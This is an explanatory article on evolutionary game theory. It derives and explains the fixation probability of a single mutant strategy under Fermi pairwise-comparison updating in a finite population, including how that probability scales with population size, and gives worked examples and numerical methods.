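# How likely a single mutant strategy is to take over a finite population under pairwise-comparison updating, and how that probability scales with population size

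## What does it mean for a single mutant to invade or take over a finite population?

Evolutionary game theory is the study of populations whose members earn payoffs by interacting with one another, and in which behaviours that earn more tend to become more common. These behaviours can spread genetically, when successful types leave more offspring, or culturally, when individuals copy others who do well. The field dates from the 1970s, when John Maynard Smith and George Price equated the payoff from a game with reproductive fitness (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009, *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*).

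Much of the early theory assumed an infinitely large population, where chance averages out and a differential equation, the replicator equation, gives the share of each strategy at every moment. In a finite population, chance always has some effect, so a lower-earning strategy occasionally spreads to everyone, and a higher-earning one often disappears while only a few individuals play it. A mutant's success is therefore measured by its fixation probability, written ρ, which is the probability that the descendants or imitators of one individual with a new strategy eventually make up the whole population.

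### The model

A population has N members. At the start everyone plays strategy B, the resident, except for one individual who plays strategy A, the mutant. Members interact in pairs, and four numbers describe what they earn:

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | a | b |
| B earns | c | d |

Comparing a with c shows which strategy does better when almost everyone plays A, and comparing b with d shows which does better when almost everyone plays B. If a > c and d > b, each strategy does better when it is common, and the two form a coordination pair. If a < c and b > d, each does better when it is rare, and they form a coexistence pair. If the same strategy does better in both comparisons, it dominates the other.

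The population is well mixed: everyone meets everyone else equally often, and nobody has neighbours. Nobody plays against themselves either. When j individuals play A, each of them faces j − 1 other A players and N − j B players, so the average payoffs are

π_A(j) = [a(j − 1) + b(N − j)] / (N − 1)

π_B(j) = [cj + d(N − j − 1)] / (N − 1)

Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues used these averages in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004). Averages are reasonable if individuals play many games between strategy changes, so that luck in any one game hardly matters.

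Leaving out self-interaction affects payoffs in small populations. In the donation game, a cooperator pays a cost κ to give the other player a benefit of 1, and a defector does nothing. For a cooperating mutant among defectors, this means a = 1 − κ, b = −κ, c = 1 and d = 0. With these values, a cooperator always earns κ + 1/(N − 1) less than a defector. The second term arises because a defector can receive a benefit from every cooperator, including the one it is being compared with, but a cooperator cannot receive its own. With κ = 0.1, the gap is 0.21 in a population of 10 and 0.11 in a population of 100.

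Strategies change by copying, one individual at a time. In each step a random individual, the focal individual, compares its payoff with that of a random other, the role model, and adopts the role model's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β × (role model's payoff − own payoff)))

This is called the Fermi rule, after a function of the same shape in statistical physics. The intensity of selection, β, sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. At β = 0, the probability of copying is one half whatever the payoffs are. When β is very large, individuals almost always copy those who earn more and almost never copy those who earn less. At intermediate values, they sometimes copy someone who earns less or fail to copy someone who earns more. With β = 10, an individual copies a role model who earns 0.1 more than itself with probability 0.73, and one who earns 0.1 less with probability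 0.27. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023), in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, combine the Fermi rule with the same average payoffs. They set β = 10 in most of their simulations and call that an intermediate intensity.

The rule depends only on payoff differences, so adding the same amount to all four payoffs changes nothing, as Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007) point out in *Pairwise comparison and selection temperature in evolutionary game dynamics*. Multiplying all four payoffs by some factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor.

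With one mutant among 100 individuals, an average of 98 steps in 100 pair two residents, and these steps change nothing because both already use the same strategy. Of the remaining two steps, on average, one has the mutant as the focal individual, which may give up A, and one has it as the role model, in which case a resident may adopt A.

### Where the process comes from

Modelling a finite population one replacement at a time goes back to 1958, when the statistician Patrick Moran proposed a model in which one individual reproduces and its offspring replaces a random member. Nowak and colleagues made reproduction in that model depend on payoffs from a game. The resulting frequency-dependent Moran process is an alternative to Fermi copying and has its own formulas, but the name is used loosely. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025), for example, applies the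 Fermi rule under the name "Moran process".

The exponential form of the rule came to game theory from physics. Lawrence Blume, in *The statistical mechanics of strategic interaction* (1993), placed players on a lattice and let them revise their strategies at random, with higher-payoff choices more likely. His players chose among the strategies open to them rather than copying others. Szabó and Tőke added copying in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice* (1998), where a random player picks one of its neighbours and adopts that neighbour's strategy with the Fermi probability. They chose this rule partly because it suited their approximation method, and wrote it with a noise level K, which equals 1/β.

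Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, applied the rule, previously used on lattices, to a well-mixed population and named the process "pairwise comparison". They summed payoffs over all encounters, whereas the formulas above average them. Payoff differences in their version are therefore N − 1 times as large, and a given β in their paper corresponds to a β that is N − 1 times larger here. Comparing numbers between papers requires checking which convention each one uses. The rule is still widely used, and *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) lists it, under the name Fermi imitation, among the common ways of modelling evolution in a population.

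### Why everyone ends up playing the same strategy

Once the last A player has switched to B, no one is left to copy A from, so the population stays all B. Likewise, a population that becomes all A stays all A. These two states are called absorbing because the process can enter them but not leave.

The population must also become uniform eventually. For any finite β, the Fermi probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so every mixed population has a positive probability of becoming uniform within N − 1 steps through a run of changes in the same direction. Let p be the smallest such probability over all mixed populations. The probability that the population is still mixed after m stretches of N − 1 steps is at most (1 − p)^m, which shrinks to zero as m grows.

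The argument puts no useful limit on how long fixation takes. Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak considered a snowdrift game, a coexistence pair in which each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, with only 20 individuals. Fixation of one strategy or the other is certain in that game, but starting from a single cooperator, the average time until the population became uniform was about 10⁹ steps at β = 1 and 10⁴² steps at β = 3 (with summed payoffs).

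All this depends on imitation being the only source of change. Some economists use "pairwise comparison" for a different rule, in which an individual draws a candidate strategy from all possible strategies and switches only if the candidate would earn a higher payoff than its current one. Under that rule, a strategy that nobody plays can return whenever it would earn a higher payoff, so a uniform population need not be a final state. Traulsen and Hauert call dynamics in which lost strategies stay lost "non-innovative", and the Fermi rule without mutation belongs to that class.

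### The neutral benchmark

The population can end only with all A players or none, and ρ is the probability that it ends with all A after starting with one. A value of ρ is large or small relative to the probability that A would take over by chance alone.

Suppose that A and B always earn the same payoff, or that β = 0. Suppose also that each of the N initial individuals has a unique tag, which is copied along with its strategy. By the argument above, one tag eventually fills the population. Payoffs don't affect which tag does, and nothing else distinguishes the individuals, so each tag has the same chance, 1/N. The mutant carries one of these tags, so its fixation probability is 1/N. For k initial mutants, the probability is k/N.

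Nowak and colleagues therefore say that selection favours A replacing B when ρ > 1/N. This standard is modest, since a mutant in a population of 1,000 can meet it and still fail to take over 998 times out of 1,000.

### Three meanings of "invade"

In the literature, "invade" refers to at least three different events, and some apparent disagreements are about what the word means.

In one usage, a mutant invades if it earns more than the residents while it is rare. The classical evolutionarily stable strategy relies on this sense, and the review *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes such a strategy as immune to invasion by a minority playing something else. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) applies the idea to finite populations, where selection favours A invading B if a single A player has a higher fitness than the B players around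 it. This test is easy to apply because it needs only the payoffs at j = 1, but it does not cover what happens later. Nor does a higher payoff guarantee the mutant's survival. With β = 1 and a payoff advantage of 0.1, the first change in the number of mutants is still a drop to zero with probability 0.475.

Other authors count an invasion as successful once the mutant has survived this early danger, whether or not the residents survive. In *The speed of vaccination rollout and the risk of pathogen adaptation*, a vaccine-escape variant has invaded once it is no longer so rare that it will very probably die out. It may then replace the original pathogen or coexist with it. Badali and Zilman (2020), in *Effects of niche overlap on coexistence, fixation and invasion*, set the threshold at half the population. Reaching some fixed positive share is more precisely called establishment, and its probability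 can be much higher than ρ.

In the strictest usage, invasion means takeover. Nowak and colleagues define ρ as the probability that a single A individual will "invade and take over" a population of B players. But their definition of evolutionary stability, in the same paper, uses "A invading B" to mean only that a lone mutant has the higher fitness. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* also defines "invasion probability" in two ways within one figure, as the probability that an invader entering an empty community lasts at least 20 generations and as the probability that a resident goes extinct before the invader it faces.

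A mutant can be at a disadvantage when rare and still have a better chance of taking over than a neutral mutant. Taylor and colleagues give the example of a coordination game with payoffs a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2 and d = 2. A lone A player earns 1.8 while the residents earn slightly more than 2, so selection opposes A invading B at every population size. Yet under the Moran process, A's fixation probability ρ exceeds the neutral value 1/N for all population sizes from 10 to 76. If A spreads by luck at first, its players meet each other more often and earn 2.9 when they do, which in populations of moderate size more than makes up for the poor start. *Invasion and effective size of graph-structured populations* distinguishes invasion analysis, which looks at the expected change over a single step just after the mutant appears, from the fixation probability, which takes in every path from one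 individual to the whole population.

### How the probability can depend on population size

For large N, the fixation probability can behave in very different ways. The exact formula gives the following values at β = 1:

| Payoffs (a, b, c, d) | N = 10 | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | Dependence on N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1: mutant always earns 0.1 less | 0.061 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | exponential |
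| 0, 0, 0, 0: no difference | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | power law, 1/N |
| 1, 0, 0, 0: mutant gains only from other mutants | 0.21 | 0.074 | 0.025 | power law, about 1/√N |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0: mutant always earns 0.1 more | 0.15 | 0.095 | 0.095 | constant |

Exponential decline means that adding a fixed number of individuals divides the probability by a fixed factor. For the mutant that always earns 0.1 less, every ten extra individuals divide it by about 2.7, so a few hundred make takeover practically impossible. Under a power law, the probability falls by a fixed factor each time N is multiplied by a fixed amount. A population ten times larger makes takeover ten times rarer for the neutral mutant and roughly three times rarer for the one that gains from its own kind. Takeover by a neutral mutant in a population of 1,000 needs a thousand attempts on average, so it will eventually happen if new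 mutants keep appearing. The mutant with a permanent advantage has practically the same chance among 1,000 residents as among 100, because its fate is decided while it is rare, but more than nine in ten such mutants still die out.

Selection can favor a mutant even when its probability of takeover is lower in larger populations. The mutant that gains only from other mutants is twice as likely to take over as a neutral mutant at N = 10 and 25 times as likely at N = 1,000, although its own probability of takeover falls as N increases.

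The contrast between the top and bottom rows holds beyond the Fermi rule. *Moran-type bounds for the fixation probability in a frequency-dependent Wright-Fisher model* (2016) proves that, in a process that replaces the whole population each generation, if one type is always better, the fixation probability of a disadvantageous mutant falls exponentially with N, while that of an advantageous mutant stays above a positive constant. The pattern can be less regular at small and moderate N. *More can be better* (2022) identifies twelve orderings of the four payoffs for which ρ rises with N over some range of population sizes. One reason is that a mutant in a larger population meets mostly residents during its first steps, which helps it if it does well against them.

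## How is the fixation probability calculated exactly?

Only one individual revises its strategy at a time, so the number of mutants changes by at most one per step. This makes the process a birth-death chain. Its fixation probability depends only on the ratio of the probability of losing a mutant to the probability of gaining one, for each number of mutants from 1 to N − 1. Under the Fermi rule, this ratio is a simple exponential, which keeps the exact formula short.

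### Gaining and losing one mutant

Suppose that i individuals play A, and write Δ(i) = π_A(i) − π_B(i) for their payoff advantage, which is negative if they earn less than the residents. The population gains a mutant if the focal individual is a resident, the role model is a mutant, and the resident copies. It loses one if the roles are reversed and the mutant copies. The probabilities of these two events are

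T⁺(i) = (N − i)/N × i/(N − 1) × 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ(i)))

T⁻(i) = i/N × (N − i)/(N − 1) × 1/(1 + exp(βΔ(i)))

The chance of drawing a mixed pair is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one is divided by the other:

γ(i) = T⁻(i)/T⁺(i) = [1 + exp(−βΔ(i))] / [1 + exp(βΔ(i))] = exp(−βΔ(i))

The last step holds because exp(−x) × (1 + exp(x)) = exp(−x) + 1.

Because of this cancellation, some differences between published models have no effect on ρ. Traulsen and Hauert, for instance, write N instead of N − 1 in the chance of drawing a mixed pair, as if an individual could draw itself as its role model. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, point out that in some earlier versions either member of the pair could switch, which doubles both T⁺ and T⁻. Such changes affect the speed of the process but not γ(i).

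### Solving the recursion

Let φ(i) be the probability that A takes over when i individuals play it. Then φ(0) = 0, φ(N) = 1, and the fixation probability of a single mutant is ρ = φ(1). For the values in between, φ(i) is an average over the possible results of the next step:

φ(i) = T⁻(i) φ(i − 1) + [1 − T⁺(i) − T⁻(i)] φ(i) + T⁺(i) φ(i + 1)

Subtracting φ(i) from both sides and rearranging gives

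φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = γ(i) × [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)]

So each additional mutant raises the chance of takeover by γ(i) times as much as the one before it. The first increment is φ(1) − φ(0) = ρ. The second is γ(1)ρ, the third is γ(1)γ(2)ρ, and so on up to the Nth. Together the N increments lead from 0 to 1, so they add up to 1:

ρ × [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)···γ(N − 1)] = 1

Dividing by the bracket gives ρ for any birth-death chain. The derivation fails for processes in which the number of mutants can change by more than one in a single step, such as the Wright-Fisher process, which replaces the whole population each generation.

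Under the Fermi rule, each γ is an exponential, and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. The products become sums, and the result is

**ρ = 1 / (1 + Σ_{k=1}^{N−1} exp(−β Σ_{i=1}^{k} Δ(i)))**

Suppose that in a population of three, the mutant always earns 2 less than the residents and β = 0.5. Then γ(1) = γ(2) = e ≈ 2.72, and the increments are ρ, 2.72ρ and 7.39ρ. These sum to 1, so ρ ≈ 1/11.1 ≈ 0.09, compared with 0.33 for a neutral mutant.

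The denominator has N terms, counting the 1 at the front. If β = 0, all of them equal 1 and ρ = 1/N. Otherwise, term k is above 1 if the payoff differences up to k mutants add up to a disadvantage, and below 1 if they add up to an advantage. Selection therefore favours the mutant (ρ > 1/N) exactly when the N terms average less than 1. Early differences matter more than late ones, since Δ(1) enters every term except the first, while Δ(N − 1) enters only the last.

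A population that starts with k mutants has already climbed the first k increments, so

φ(k) = ρ × (1 + Σ_{m=1}^{k−1} exp(−β Σ_{i=1}^{m} Δ(i)))

Recent work still relies on the single-mutant formula. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (2023) starts with a population that always defects and uses the formula to decide whether each new strategy replaces the current resident. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* uses such fixation probabilities to calculate how much time a population spends in each uniform state. Both calculations require only the four payoffs for each pair of strategies, however complicated the underlying game is.

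### The payoff difference and its 1/N terms

Subtracting the two average payoffs gives

Δ(i) = [(a − b − c + d) i + N(b − d) − a + d] / (N − 1)

This is a straight line in i, which Altrock and Traulsen write as Δ(i) = ui + v, with

u = (a − b − c + d)/(N − 1)

v = [N(b − d) − a + d]/(N − 1)

Adding up the first k differences gives uk(k + 1)/2 + vk.

If individuals also played against themselves, the difference would depend only on the mutants' share x = i/N and would equal (b − d) + (a − b − c + d)x. Leaving out self-interaction subtracts

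[(a − b)(1 − x) + (c − d)x] / (N − 1)

from this. The correction to any single payoff difference is small in a large population. But the later exponents add up nearly N of these corrections, and the total does not shrink as N grows.

For example, in the donation game with κ = 0.1, N = 100 and β = 10, ignoring the correction makes a cooperator's fixation probability about 21,000 times too high.

### A constant difference

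If a − b − c + d = 0, then u = 0 and the mutant's advantage is the same at every number of mutants. Game theorists call this condition "equal gains from switching", since changing from B to A alters an individual's payoff by the same amount whether the co-player uses A or B. Call the constant difference δ. The denominator is then a geometric series, and

ρ = [1 − exp(−βδ)] / [1 − exp(−βδN)]

For k initial mutants, the numerator becomes 1 − exp(−βδk). When δ = 0, the expression is 0/0, and its limit is the neutral value, which is 1/N for a single mutant and k/N for k mutants.

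Population geneticists have long used the same expression for a mutant whose fitness is r times that of the residents at every frequency, with r = exp(βδ). The expression is exact because it comes from summing a geometric series. Traulsen and colleagues (2006) present it together with an approximation and give one error estimate for both, but only the approximation has an error.

### The error-function approximation

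When u is not zero, the exponents are quadratic in k and the sum has no such closed form. Traulsen and colleagues replaced it with an integral. For a coordination pair, u is positive and the terms of the sum lie on a bell-shaped curve. The area under such a curve can be written with the error function, erf(x) = (2/√π) ∫₀ˣ exp(−y²) dy, which also gives the probabilities of the normal distribution. In the notation used here, their result is

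φ(k) ≈ [erf(ξ(k)) − erf(ξ(0))] / [erf(ξ(N)) − erf(ξ(0))], with ξ(k) = √(β/(2u)) × (uk + v)

Traulsen and Hauert's review includes an additional factor of √(N − 1) in ξ. This factor is correct for summed payoffs but does not apply when u and v come from average payoffs.

For a coexistence pair, u is negative and the square root is imaginary. As Traulsen and colleagues explained in 2007, the formula still holds because the error function of an imaginary number is also imaginary, so the factor √−1 cancels between numerator and denominator.

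The 2006 paper gives the approximation's error as order N⁻². This is right if selection is weak enough that neighbouring terms of the sum are almost equal, with βΔ(i) shrinking in proportion to 1/N. With a fixed β and average payoffs, the relative error in ρ may not shrink at all as N grows. The payoffs a = 4, b = 1, c = 3 and d = 2 define a stag hunt, a coordination game in which mutual cooperation has the highest payoff and cooperating alone has the lowest. For N = 20 and β = 1, the exact sum gives a cooperator a fixation probability of 3.92 × 10⁻⁴, while the error-function formula gives 4.10 × 10⁻⁴, which is 5% too high.

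Increasing the population size barely reduces the relative error, which levels off at about 4%. The error comes mainly from the numerator, where the integral replaces a single term, equal to 1, with the area under a steep curve around it. At β = 0.1 the curve is nearly flat and the error is below 0.1%. At β = 10 the formula's result is about 15 times too high in large populations. The approximation is useful for seeing how ρ depends on the payoffs, but the exact sum is safer for numerical values when selection is strong.

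### Comparing takeover in the two directions

The same recursion also shows how the chance of a single A taking over a B population compares with the chance of a single B taking over an A population. Write ρ_A and ρ_B for these two probabilities. A single B among N − 1 A players takes over exactly when the A players fail to, so ρ_B = 1 − φ(N − 1). This is the last of the N increments, φ(N) − φ(N − 1), which equals ρ_A γ(1)γ(2)···γ(N − 1). Therefore

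ρ_A/ρ_B = exp(β Σ_{i=1}^{N−1} Δ(i))

The long sum in the denominator of ρ has disappeared. What remains is the total of the payoff differences over all mixed populations:

Σ_{i=1}^{N−1} Δ(i) = N(a + b − c − d)/2 − a + d

For large N, the first part outweighs the rest unless a + b and c + d are equal. A is then more likely to replace B than B is to replace A if a + b > c + d. In a coordination pair, this condition means that A is risk-dominant, which makes it the better choice for a player who thinks the co-player is equally likely to use either strategy. The intensity of selection affects the size of the ratio but not which strategy it favours.

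At small N, the remaining part can reverse which strategy is more likely to replace the other. Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, give the example a = 10, b = 3, c = 11 and d = 1, for which the total is N/2 − 9. B is more likely to replace A when N is below 18, A is more likely to replace B when N is above 18, and the two probabilities are equal at N = 18. Antal and colleagues attribute the reversal to individuals not playing against themselves. If individuals did, A would be more likely to replace B exactly when a + b > c + d, at every N.

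The ratio can be high even when both mutants are unlikely to take over. In the stag hunt above, a + b and c + d both equal 5, so the total is −2 for any population size. At β = 1, a single defector is therefore e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to take over as a single cooperator. But for N = 20, the probabilities are 0.0029 for the defector and 0.0004 for the cooperator, both far below the neutral value of 0.05.

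### A worked Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, yet two cooperators get higher payoffs than two defectors. The 2006 paper used a population of N = 20 and payoffs of R = 3 for mutual cooperation, S = 1 for cooperating with a defector, T = 4 for defecting against a cooperator and P = 2 for mutual defection. With cooperation as the mutant strategy, these payoffs are a = 3, b = 1, c = 4 and d = 2.

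These payoffs satisfy a − b − c + d = 0, so the difference is constant:

δ = [20 × (1 − 2) − 3 + 2]/19 = −21/19 ≈ −1.105

The case of a single cooperator confirms this. The cooperator meets only defectors and earns 1. Each defector meets one cooperator and 18 other defectors, and earns (4 + 36)/19 = 40/19 on average.

At β = 0.1, βδ = −0.1105, and the closed form gives

ρ = (e^0.1105 − 1)/(e^2.2105 − 1) = 0.1169/8.1205 ≈ 0.014

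At β = 1, the same calculation gives about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The table adds the chances of larger groups of cooperators.

| Cooperators at the start | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.33 |

At β = 1, cooperators still lose two times out of three when they make up 19 of the 20 individuals. The bottom row also gives the probability that a single defector takes over a population of cooperators, which is 0.12 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1. The ratio of a single cooperator's fixation probability to a single defector's is exp(−21β) in both cases, as the ratio identity requires.

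### How the simulations compare

Traulsen and colleagues tested their formulas by simulating this Prisoner's Dilemma, a stag hunt and a snowdrift game, all with N = 20. For each starting number of cooperators and each intensity of selection, they ran the process 10,000 times and recorded the share of runs in which cooperators took over. They report that the simulated points "coincide perfectly" with the calculated curves.

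In the snowdrift game, the chance of takeover hardly changes between 5 and 15 initial cooperators. With summed payoffs, it stays at about 15% for β = 0.05 and about 2% for β = 0.1.

The agreement is good evidence for the calculated probabilities that are not too close to zero. With 10,000 runs, the standard error of an estimated probability is at most 0.005, too small to see on a plot that runs from 0 to 1. Confidence in very small probabilities has to come from the derivation. At ρ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, one takeover is expected in about two billion runs, so 10,000 runs would almost certainly produce none, even if the true value were a hundred times higher.

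Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, show that to keep the probability of an error larger than ε below a tolerance δ, the number of simulation runs should exceed ρ(1 − ρ)/(ε²δ). Estimating the single cooperator's fixation probability to within 10% of the true value, with a 1% risk of missing that target, then takes about 680,000 runs at β = 0.1 and about 20 trillion at β = 1. Hindersin and colleagues call the inequality behind this rule very conservative, so fewer runs would often be enough, but simulation is still a poor way to measure the probability of a very rare takeover.

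### Computing the sum without overflow

Evaluating the exact formula takes much less computation. A program that followed the formula literally would recompute every product from the beginning, which takes N(N − 1)/2 evaluations of γ, or 499,500 for a population of 1,000. Hindersin and colleagues keep the running product and multiply it by one new factor at a time, which takes only 999 evaluations.

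The numbers in this calculation can become too large for a computer to store. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (Blanchard, Higham and Higham, 2019) gives the limits of double precision as about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ for the largest number and about 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴ for the smallest positive one. An exponential therefore overflows when its exponent exceeds about 710 and becomes zero when its exponent is below about −744. In an example from Hindersin and colleagues with payoffs 1, 2, 3 and 4, N = 20 and β = 100, a single factor γ is about 10⁸⁴, so the product of four such factors is already too large to store. Under weaker selection, the overflow occurs at a larger population size. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above and β = 1, the sum overflows once the population reaches about 710. A program that treats the overflowing sum as infinite then returns ρ = 0.

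The remedy is to work with the exponents and leave the exponentials until last. Let

E(k) = −β[uk(k + 1)/2 + vk] for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

so that E(0) = 0 stands for the 1 at the front of the denominator. Let M be the largest of these N exponents. Taking the factor exp(M) out of the sum gives

ln ρ = −M − ln(Σ_{k=0}^{N−1} exp(E(k) − M))

None of the exponents in this sum is positive, so nothing can overflow. The largest term is exactly 1, so any term that underflows to zero is too small to affect the total. Blanchard and colleagues analysed the rounding errors and found that shifting the exponents this way is about as accurate as the direct formula where the direct formula works. The function logsumexp in the Python library SciPy uses the same shift.

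They also recommend summing all the terms except the largest and using the library function log1p to compute ln(1 + s), where s is that sum. This helps when a mutant is almost certain to take over. If s = 10⁻²⁰, for example, ordinary arithmetic rounds 1 + s to 1, so the computed logarithm is 0 and the small chance of failure is lost, while log1p keeps it.

The result should be kept as ln ρ, because ρ itself may be too small to store. In the example with β = 100, the largest exponent is M = 3,700 and the other terms are negligible, so ln ρ = −3,700 and ρ is about 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁷.

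## Why does the probability fall exponentially with population size for some pairs of strategies?

The number of mutants changes by at most one per step, so to take over, mutants must pass through every state in which they earn less than the residents. Suppose they earn 0.1 less whenever they make up less than a fifth of the population. They then have to pass through 19 such states in a population of 100, and 199 in a population of 1,000. In each of these states, the number of mutants is exp(−0.1β) times as likely to rise as to fall, and these factors multiply. A population ten times as large has about ten times as many factors, so their product is roughly the tenth power of what it was, and the probability of takeover falls exponentially with N.

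### The barrier function

The exact formula already contains this product. Counting the 1 at the front as the term k = 0, it is

1/ρ = Σ_{k=0}^{N−1} exp(−β Σ_{i=1}^{k} Δ(i))

The exponent of term k is β times the payoff disadvantage that the mutants accumulate as their number grows from 1 to k. In a large population, the disadvantage at a share x of mutants is close to −(b − d) − (a − b − c + d)x. Neighbouring states are 1/N apart, so adding up the disadvantages gives about N times the area under this line from 0 to k/N. That area is the barrier function:

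V(x) = −(b − d)x − (a − b − c + d)x²/2

V rises where mutants earn less than residents and falls where they earn more. Its largest value from x = 0 to x = 1 is the barrier height, H. Since V(0) = 0, H is never negative.

Replacing the sum by an area and ignoring the 1/N terms in the payoffs both introduce errors, but these can be written out exactly:

−Σ_{i=1}^{k} Δ(i) = N V(k/N) + R(k)

R(k) = [N V(k/N) + (a + b + c − 3d)k/2] / (N − 1)

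Because k is smaller than N, R(k) stays within fixed limits however large the population is. The formula for ρ becomes

1/ρ = Σ_{k=0}^{N−1} exp(βN V(k/N) + βR(k))

The part of the exponent that contains V grows in proportion to N, and the part that contains R does not.

*Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (Assaf and Mobilia, 2010) derives the same function using the WKB approximation, a method from physics. The method expresses an unknown probability as the exponential of N times a smooth function and solves for that function. For the Fermi rule, the solution is quadratic in x and equals βV(x) up to a sign that depends on the type of game.

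### Why the largest term decides

Let M be the largest of the N exponents. All the terms are positive, so their sum is at least exp(M), and it is at most N exp(M). Therefore

exp(−M)/N ≤ ρ ≤ exp(−M)

M differs from βNH by no more than a constant. One reason is that R(k) is limited. The other is that the highest point of V may lie between two neighbouring values of k/N, but V changes by at most a multiple of 1/N over that distance, and multiplying by N leaves a constant. Taking logarithms gives

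**ρ = exp(−βNH + o(N))**

where o(N) stands for anything that becomes negligible compared with N. Here the error in the exponent grows no faster than ln N. If H is positive, ρ falls exponentially. If H is zero, the same inequalities show that ρ is at least a constant divided by N.

H is positive if either of two payoff inequalities holds. If b < d, V rises above zero from the start. If a + b < c + d, V ends above zero, because V(1) = [(d − b) + (c − a)]/2. If neither holds, V starts level or downwards and ends at or below zero. Because V is a parabola, it then cannot rise above zero in between. If it curves upwards, it lies below the straight line joining its ends, and if it curves downwards, it lies below its initial tangent. So the fixation probability falls exponentially if and only if the mutant earns less than the residents while it is rare, or earns less on average over all mutant shares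 from 0 to 1.

Antal and Scheuring (2006), in *Fixation of Strategies for an Evolutionary Game in Finite Populations*, used the largest-term argument for the Moran process. They wrote each term of the sum as the Nth power of a function of the mutants' share, and sorted pairs of strategies by where that function is largest. *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process in evolutionary games with two strategies* (2018) also starts from the observation that terms near the maximum make up almost the whole sum. Some of Antal and Scheuring's steps were approximations without error bounds. Sample and Allen (2016), in *The limits of weak selection and large population size*, confirmed most of the results with rigorous proofs.

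### Where the barrier is highest

The position of the highest point depends on the type of pair and determines the factor in front of the exponential, which the o(N) term leaves unspecified.

**Dominated mutant (b < d and a < c).** Mutants earn less at every share, so V rises all the way and is highest at x = 1:

H = [(d − b) + (c − a)]/2

This is the average of the disadvantage when mutants are rare and the disadvantage when they are common. The last term of the sum is the largest. Going backwards from it, each term is smaller than the next by a factor close to exp(−β(c − a)), so the terms near the end form a geometric series and

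ρ ≈ [1 − exp(−β(c − a))] × exp(−βNH − β(a − d))

For the mutant that always earns 0.1 less, with β = 1 and N = 100, this gives 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, which matches the exact formula's value to two digits.

**Coordination pair (b < d and a > c).** Mutants earn less while they are rare and more once their share exceeds

x* = (d − b)/[(d − b) + (a − c)]

V rises up to x* and falls beyond it, so H = V(x*). The disadvantage shrinks in a straight line from d − b to zero over the distance x*, and the area of that triangle is

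H = (d − b)² / (2[(d − b) + (a − c)])

The initial disadvantage, d − b, is squared in the formula for H because it affects both the height and the width of the triangle. Halving d − b reduces H to between a quarter and a half of its former value, and close to a quarter if a − c is much larger than d − b.

Here the largest term has neighbours of almost the same size on both sides. Their sizes follow a bell curve whose width grows like √N, and together they add up to about √(2πN/(β[(d − b) + (a − c)])) times the largest term. This puts a factor of order N^(−1/2) in front of the exponential:

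ρ ≈ √(β[(d − b) + (a − c)]/(2πN)) × exp(−β[(N + 1)H + (a + b + c − 3d)x*/2])

For the earlier stag hunt (a = 4, b = 1, c = 3, d = 2), H is 0.25. With N = 20 and β = 1, the approximation is about 2% above the exact value.

**Dominant mutant (b > d and a > c).** V falls from the start and H = 0. The largest term is the first one, the 1 at the front, and each of the next terms is smaller than the one before by a factor close to exp(−β(b − d)). The sum of this series does not grow with N, and

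ρ → 1 − exp(−β(b − d))

The probability tends to a constant below one even though the mutant is better in every state, a result Antal and Scheuring called particularly surprising. Only b and d affect the limit, because whether the mutant takes over is decided while it is rare and meets almost only residents. With β = 10 and an advantage of 0.5, about one mutant in 150 fails.

For a **coexistence pair (b > d and a < c)**, V first falls and then rises, so its highest point is at one end. If c − a is smaller than b − d, V(1) is negative, the first terms make up almost the whole sum, and ρ tends to the same limit as for a dominant mutant. If c − a is larger, V(1) is positive, H = V(1), and ρ falls exponentially with the same leading formula as for a dominated mutant.

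In the second case, the barrier comes late in the mutants' spread. A single mutant earns more than the residents and has a good chance of spreading to a substantial share of the population, but the last residents must be eliminated while they earn more than the mutants. The sign of V(1) determines whether mutants or residents almost always take over a mixed population.

Suppose strategy A earns 0.3 more than strategy B when A is rare, and B earns 0.1 more than A when B is rare (a = d = 0, b = 0.3, c = 0.1). With β = 1 and N = 100, a single A player takes over with probability 0.25. A single B player takes over with probability only 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, although it too starts with an advantage.

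If c − a and b − d are equal, V is zero at both ends and both contribute to the sum. Antal and Scheuring gave the two ends equal weight and concluded that the probability is half that of a dominant mutant. Sample and Allen showed that the weights generally differ. Under the Fermi rule, the term at the far end is exp(β(a − d)) instead of 1, and the limit is

ρ → [1 − exp(−β(b − d))] / [1 + exp(β(a − d))]

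For a snowdrift game with a = 3, b = 2, c = 4, d = 1 and β = 1, this is 0.075, whereas equal weights would give 0.32. The difference comes entirely from the terms R(k), which do not affect the exponential rate.

### The lemma of Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak

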